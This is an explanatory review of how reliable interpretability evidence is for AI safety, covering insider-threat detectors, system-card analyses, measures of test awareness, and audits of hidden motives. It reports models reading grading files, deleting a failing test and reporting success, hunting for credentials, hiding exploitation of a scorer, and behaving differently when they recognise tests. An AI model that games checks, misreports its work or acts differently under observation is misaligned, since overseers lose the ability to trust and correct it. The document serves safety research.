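Some organisations monitor their employees' computer activity for misuse, such as copying confidential files before leaving the job. A wrong explanation of an alert could lead an employer to accuse someone because of an unusual but innocent day. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) audited such explanations using mostly simulated workplace records.

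The detector is a language model trained on the records of workers with no known misuse. It reads each day's activity as text and scores the day by its average loss per token, so days that are hard to predict score high. But the text also includes a profile with the worker's role and simulated personality. Suppose half the tokens belong to the profile. A worker with an average loss of 3 on the profile and 1 on behaviour scores 2, while a colleague with 1 on the profile and 2 on behaviour scores 1.5, even though the colleague behaved more unusually.

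Angdembay tested how well the scores separated each insider's days of misuse from the same person's normal days. The AUROC was 0.684 with all tokens and 0.851 with only the behaviour tokens. The usual evaluation compares days across the whole workforce, and in this test 99.5% of its comparisons were between different people. It therefore measures very little of what an analyst needs to know when reviewing one worker's alerts.

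An alert's explanation consists of five SAE features that are more active on days of misuse than in a comparison group. In the smaller of two simulated datasets, the chosen features were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, all from two people. A different comparison group would have produced a largely different set of features. A feature that seems to represent "insider behaviour" may therefore represent one person's habits, and could count against an innocent colleague who shares them.

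In the larger dataset, removing the five features made behaviour harder to predict on days of misuse, so the model did use them. But the effect, relative to removing other features, was smaller on those days than on matched normal days, so there is no sign that the five features matter especially for misuse.

Angdembay also asked how much such results depend on the control, which is a change to the activation that resembles the removal as closely as possible but leaves the chosen features alone. Finding the closest change requires a metric, a rule for how much a change in each neuron counts. The tipping radius estimates how far the metric would have to move to erase the measured effect:

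r* = 2|θ| ÷ ‖c‖₁

Here θ is the difference in loss between the removal and the control. Each entry of c is the rate at which θ changes with one neuron's weight in the metric, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those rates. If θ is 4 and ‖c‖₁ is 80, r* is 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.11, a metric that changes the relative weight of any two neurons by at most 11% could erase the effect.

In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between two standard metrics. Moving the metric that far in the worst direction removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size mostly left the effect intact, so an honest analyst is unlikely to erase it by accident. But someone who wanted a particular conclusion could search for a metric that supports it, and the usual robustness checks would probably miss this. For several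 of the detectors trained on workplace records, the effect was too small to measure reliably even before the metric was changed.

The audit measured scores and the effects of changing activations. It included no analysts or real accusations, so it doesn't show that these explanations lead to worse decisions. Angdembay recommends fixing the metric in advance, reporting the tipping radius and disclosing the comparison group. A worker who wanted to contest an alert would need to know at least the comparison group.

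### Good scores for interpretability agents

An auditor can't inspect every part of a large model, so researchers are building AI agents to do it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built one with Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). For each part of a network known to matter for some task, the agent proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and describes what the part does. The researchers used GPT-5 to compare its descriptions with those that human experts had published for six tasks, and the agent seemed competitive with the experts.

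This test was partly flawed because Claude could answer some of it without doing experiments. One task was to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. Claude could list the relevant parts of GPT-2 and their roles from memory, and it didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. For another task, it could guess an explanation close to the published one. An agent that succeeds this way might do much worse on a new model, where it has nothing to remember. An auditor who trusted the agent's score there would be relying on a test that didn't cover such cases.

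Memory can't fully explain the agent's accuracy, because the agent also used its experimental results. Haklay and colleagues mixed those results with shuffled ones, and accuracy on the memorised task fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. With less shuffling, accuracy hardly changed, either because the pattern was still detectable or because the agent recalled the answer.

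The experts' descriptions were also imperfect. They described one part of a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 texts, it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts. The score also didn't reward careful work. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't test its ideas scored about as well as the agent.

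Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on experts. If two parts have the same role, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. In four of five tasks, groupings that scored better on this check also tended to agree more with the experts'. But the check tests only whether parts belong together, so two parts could pass it even if the agent had described both wrongly.

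Scores for feature labels have a related flaw. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) analyzed stored data from the fuzzing tests described earlier, in which language models check marked tokens against a label. A simple rule that didn't use the label outperformed the language models on every dataset examined, because the test's design revealed the answers. The paper doesn't show that this changes which features score best. It recommends publishing the score of the best such rule beside every label score, so that an auditor can see how much of the score could be reached without the label being true.

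## Interpretability as evidence that a system is safe

Developers now publish results from probes, SAEs and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. These results can support three kinds of claim. The first is that researchers found a concept, for instance that a feature for deception was active while a model behaved in a certain way. One well-checked example is enough to support this. The second is that a detector works at a stated rate, which requires a test on labelled cases similar to those it will be used on. The third is that a danger is absent, for instance that a model has no hidden goal. This requires a method that would very probably have found the danger if it existed, whatever form it took.

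### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had held a 24-hour internal review, its first, before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a long section on the model's activations.

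Anthropic used SAE features to look for bad behaviour during training. They chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, then sampled transcripts of training episodes. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation on it was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying of those that remained.

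In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored. The model found the grading criteria. The label's accuracy hardly matters here, because anyone can read the commands and see what the model did. The feature was needed only to pick this transcript out of a very large number. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems found this way, which is probably the clearest practical benefit in the section. But the researchers present these cases as examples and give no detection rate, so we can't tell how many similar episodes the features missed.

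In another transcript, the model had to make some failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about grading, but NLA explanations referred to it on about 10% of the tokens. No SAE feature for grading was active. Anthropic trusted the explanations and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but the explanations could partly reflect the instructions, which had mentioned a reward for passing tests. The researchers also didn't test whether thoughts of grading affected what the model did.

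The steering experiments show why an active feature is hard to interpret even when its label is accurate. In one episode, the model searched another program's memory for credentials such as passwords. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model work on the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue more often. In some other cases, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common, while stronger steering made it rarer. A monitor that treats this feature as a danger signal may therefore give its highest score when the model is about to refuse.

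All these analyses used early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behaviour may not be representative of the final version. The analyses are good evidence that certain concepts were present on certain occasions, but they don't show how often the final model misbehaves.

### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Anthropic gave this reason for leaving out the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the model could commit blackmail or attempt murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests without saying so.

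Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an NLA explanation of the activation at each one. A language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

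Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model was aware that it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was under 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

The 26% depends heavily on how many tokens were sampled, because each token is another chance for a flag. If the tokens were independent, a chance of about 0.6% per token would produce this figure. With the same chance per token, sampling ten tokens would give about 6%, and sampling 200 would give about 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts.

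Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected when they made the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like ordinary requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. This lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

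These checks make it unlikely that the measure is pure noise, but they don't establish that it tracks a belief. The steering check is the weakest because the researchers derived the direction from prompts that mention testing, so the verbalizer might describe a test only because they had added that direction to the activation. On SWE-bench, some explanations named the benchmark, but a model that has seen many such problems may recognise the format without concluding that anybody is testing it.

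The measure can also miss awareness of being tested even when the model states it openly. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model said it was being tested. Even tokens right next to such statements had explanations that didn't mention a test.

Anthropic measured awareness in Mythos Preview at one token at the start of each of the model's turns. In automated safety tests, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Among about 2,700 turns of real coding work by Anthropic's staff, only seven (0.3%) showed awareness. The tests involved far more dramatic situations than ordinary coding, and Anthropic notes that false readings might be more common in real conversations where more is at stake. A probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the explanations.

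For a safety decision, it matters more whether awareness of being tested changes what the model does. Anthropic suppressed three directions related to this awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated its behavioural tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This is fairly reassuring, but suppressing a direction may leave other traces of awareness in place, so the true effect could be larger.

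Later models have the same problem. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that were easy to cheat on. This awareness reportedly affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself.

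### What changed the developers' conclusions

Interpretability has mostly added detail to system cards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicate it is aware of breaking rules as it does so. The activation evidence helps researchers understand the problem, but the evidence that the problem exists came from the model's behavior.

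Anthropic later changed its overall judgement, also because of how models behaved. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised readers to consider the test results together with the remaining failures, the findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

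*gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI also uses what it calls probes when it measures dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses to answer a question about biology, for example, may still know the answer, so OpenAI uses the probes to identify refusals and counts them as correct answers. This gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The passage doesn't specify whether these probes read activations. If a probe mistakes a real inability to answer for a refusal, the estimate is too high, which is a safer error than missing a refusal and making the model look less capable than it is.

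Google uses probes differently, to monitor Gemini for misuse. The company's claim is about detection rates, so the probes don't need to explain the model.

### A monitor for robots

When a network controls a machine, a monitor's errors can have physical consequences. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor called MIND on policies that use camera images and a written instruction to move a robot arm. The monitor reads SAE features and raises an alarm when their recent activity looks more like that of a failed attempt than a successful one.

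They named the features more carefully than most of the labelling methods described earlier do. For instance, a feature could be called "gripper closing next" only if the gripper was about to close in at least 90% of the cases where the feature was active. The name then had to pass the same test on new recordings.

Ahmed and colleagues also forced features to high values to see whether the arm responded. With the policy OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features. With another policy, π0.5, it tended to move the opposite way. Forcing the feature for one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. They conclude that the name is still correct, because the feature accurately predicts the movement and affects it. But an engineer who used the name to steer the arm would send it the wrong way.

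In simulation, the monitor caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. A monitor that read the full activation caught 95%, with false alarms on 6%.

The monitor did much worse on a physical robot. The standard version had an AUROC of 0.70 on a task in which the arm puts a pot and then a lid on a stove, and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task. Both results were consistent with guessing. The best of the versions specified in advance detected 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm. With only 11 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 43% to 90%. In the cup task, that version detected every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first.

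Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which gave the monitor few examples of failure because a human operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. This explanation is plausible, but operators will usually want to stop a failing robot quickly, so the shortage may be hard to avoid.

The written diagnoses were less reliable than the alarms. They named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA in simulation, and in 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be scored. One common mistake was confusing a lid the robot had never picked up with one it had failed to put down. Such an alarm could still be useful for stopping the arm, even if the diagnosis led an engineer to fix the wrong thing.

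### Do the tools add anything to behavioural tests?

An auditor can learn a lot about a model by asking it questions, so an interpretability tool has to reveal something the answers don't to justify the extra effort. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small language models, each trained to follow a hidden rule. For example, a model might approve a request only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input has ten fields, and the rule depends on one to four of them.

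They trained some of the models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some to give no explanation. An AI auditor saw a model's decisions on ten inputs and the output of at most one tool, then had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives the share the auditor predicted correctly, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly ±2 points.

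| Extra information for the auditor | Model gives no explanation | Model explains truthfully | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them was the best method. Otherwise, the most useful tools were gradients, which estimate how much the decision would change if a field changed slightly, and relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient method. SAE features didn't reliably help, and neither did circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs from transcoders.

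Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output could identify the fields in the rule. The two gradient methods did so with an AUC above 0.79, while SAE features were no better than guessing. The researchers think the SAE features mostly describe the input, whereas gradients reflect how the model uses it. This fits the earlier finding that a probe can detect information that makes no difference to the output.

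The test may be somewhat unfair to SAEs. Zhong and colleagues used Google's public SAEs for the original Gemma 2 model, which may not have features for rules that the model learned afterwards. The gains from gradients are also modest. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers, without looking inside the model, scored between 76.3% and 78.5%. But that program was built on the correct assumption that the hidden rule was a decision tree, and a real auditor wouldn't know what kind of rule to look for.

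Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a harder problem. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from invented research that the scoring system favours chocolate. An AI auditor succeeded if it worked out the motive behind all these habits.

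Auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them. SAEs didn't improve the success rate. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. When auditors could search the early training data, which contained the invented research, they did well by searching, and NLAs gave no benefit.

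This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something an auditor would otherwise probably miss, but the test favoured the method because the researchers trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for the hidden motive. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Anthropic also cautions that the target is a simplified example of a misaligned model.

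### What silence is worth

Even with NLAs, at least 85% of the audits missed a motive that was definitely there. An audit that finds no hidden motive is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. The same applies to a negative result from any detector with a low detection rate.

Let s be the probability of danger before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability of danger becomes

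s(1 − d) ÷ [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

One of the deception probes described earlier had a detection rate of 18.9% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent deceived a user in some task. If the probe raises no alarm, this falls to

0.1 × 0.811 ÷ (0.1 × 0.811 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 8.3%

An alarm would raise the probability of deception from 10% to 68%, as in the earlier base-rate example. An alarm from this probe is therefore good evidence of deception, but the lack of one is almost no evidence of safety. For the lack of an alarm to lower the probability from 10% to 1%, a detector with the same false alarm rate would have to catch about 91% of deceptive cases.

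Lowering the threshold can help. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the same probe caught all 37 deceptive cases in its test, so its true detection rate on cases like those is probably above 92%. If the probe then raised no alarm, a 10% suspicion of such deception would fall to less than 1%. So a lossy tool can provide fairly strong evidence against a particular, familiar kind of danger if the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

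Unfamiliar dangers are a harder problem. Suppose half of the 10% suspicion concerns deception like that in the test, which the probe always catches. The other half concerns a kind the probe doesn't respond to, so it raises an alarm only 5% of the time, as it does for honest behaviour. If the probe raises no alarm, the familiar half is ruled out but the other half remains, and the suspicion is still about 5.3%. Improving the probe on familiar cases can't lower it further.

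Repeating the audit helps only if the misses are unrelated. If 20 audits each had an independent 12% chance of finding a hidden motive, there would be a 92% chance that at least one found it. But if the NLA reads a layer where the motive doesn't appear, all 20 audits are likely to miss it for the same reason.

### How errors add up

An explanation usually depends on several steps, and each may have its own accuracy. Suppose a replacement network matches the original model's decision in 95% of cases, a probe on the replacement network correctly detects a concept in 90%, and the label on the concept is right in 80%. If the failures never overlap, they add up to 35% of cases (5% + 10% + 20%), so all three steps are correct in only 65%.

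If the failures are independent, all three steps hold in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68.4% of cases. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the figure is 80%. To find the actual figure, somebody would have to check all three steps on the same cases, because the three separate accuracy figures don't determine it.

These percentages are also averages, so the errors could be concentrated in the rare dangerous cases, as they were for the delivery robot's decision tree. A safety claim needs accuracy figures for those cases, which are usually the hardest to collect.

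### A certificate for SAEs

A mathematical guarantee might seem to avoid these problems. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* derives one for SAEs by comparing a language model with a copy in which the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer. The copy may use only features that were active on a separate calibration sample. Apart from margins for the limited amount of test data, the guarantee is

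model's loss ≤ copy's loss + average gap + Δη

Loss is the cross-entropy loss described earlier, in bits. The average gap is the average difference between the model's loss and that of a version with the full SAE. The last term covers text that needs features missing from the calibration sample. In that term, η is the probability of such text and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss.

The certificate counts as meaningful if its upper bound on the model's loss is lower than the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For Llama 3 8B, the equal-probability loss is 16.97 bits, and the model's own loss in this test is 5.29 bits. With 10,000 test samples and an SAE at layer 30, the certificate guarantees with high probability that the model's loss is at most 7.92 bits.

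Testing the model directly on the same samples gives a tighter limit of about 5.5 bits, so direct testing is a better way to learn how well the model predicts text. The certificate is meant to check whether the SAE preserves enough information for the copy to support any useful limit.

This standard is low, since the SAE at layer 20 passes even though the copy's most likely next token matches the model's only 36% of the time. Even at layer 30, the two agree on 67% of tokens. SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail regardless of the amount of test data, and at layer 4 the copy agrees with the model less than 1% of the time. The test itself may have caused some of this damage, because it kept only each SAE's strongest features, whether or not the SAE was designed to work that way.

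The guarantee covers average loss on text like the test sample, which was ordinary English web pages. The limits for paraphrases discussed earlier apply to the worst point in a small region, but a rare failure can easily go unnoticed in an average. If the copy were as wrong as possible on one text in 100,000, the average loss would change by less than 0.0002 bits. The paper also makes no claim about whether the features have accurate labels or cause the model's behaviour. A developer could therefore cite the certificate as evidence that an SAE preserves some of a model's ability to predict text, but not as evidence that the model is safe.

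### Is interpretability the right kind of evidence?

Researchers disagree about how much weight safety decisions should give to interpretability evidence. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests alone are not enough, mainly because a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same record of behaviour as one without such a goal. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and concluded that many of them call for evidence about properties, such as hidden objectives, that outside evaluators can't verify with the access they have.

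They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias, and they don't think interpretability alone can fill the gap yet. They propose that developers give evaluators enough access to use linear probes, compare models before and after training, and copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

The argument about identical records is strong, but it also applies to lossy tools. If a probe doesn't respond to the hidden goal, both models get the same score. Internal evidence still differs from behavioral evidence, because two models that will behave differently in future must differ somewhere inside, even if they behaved identically in every test. A particular tool may fail to find that difference.

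Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. The detection rate in the earlier example was only 18.9%, which suggests that the rate for one kind of deception is weak evidence of the rate for another.

Critics argue that interpretability is the wrong way to establish that a system is safe. A large model's behaviour may depend on so many small, interacting parts that any description short enough to read would leave out something important. These critics would rather put the effort into tests, monitoring and limits on what a system is allowed to do. The results from *Pando* and Google DeepMind's disappointing experience with SAEs both support their position. Seth and Sankarapu themselves describe a shift at DeepMind from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards more practical goals. But the criticism is much stronger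 against attempts to explain a whole model than against a probe with a measured detection rate, which doesn't need to explain anything. It also doesn't account for cases in which researchers used the tools to find real problems, such as the faulty training data behind Claude's answers in Russian.

A third position is that interpretability should be one of several layers of protection, in which case the tools can be useful even if they often miss dangerous models. How much they help depends on whether the other layers miss the same models. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. If they miss the same models, for instance those that are best at concealment, together they still miss 20%.

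This position fits the evidence best, but developers know little about how often different methods miss the same problems. The SAE features, probes and NLAs in Anthropic's system cards all read activations from the same model, so they probably share some misses. A model's written reasoning is a more independent source of evidence, but it may be getting less useful. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than before. Developers could measure the overlap by training many models with different hidden goals and recording which methods miss which goals. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with 720 models, but only for simple rules in a small network.
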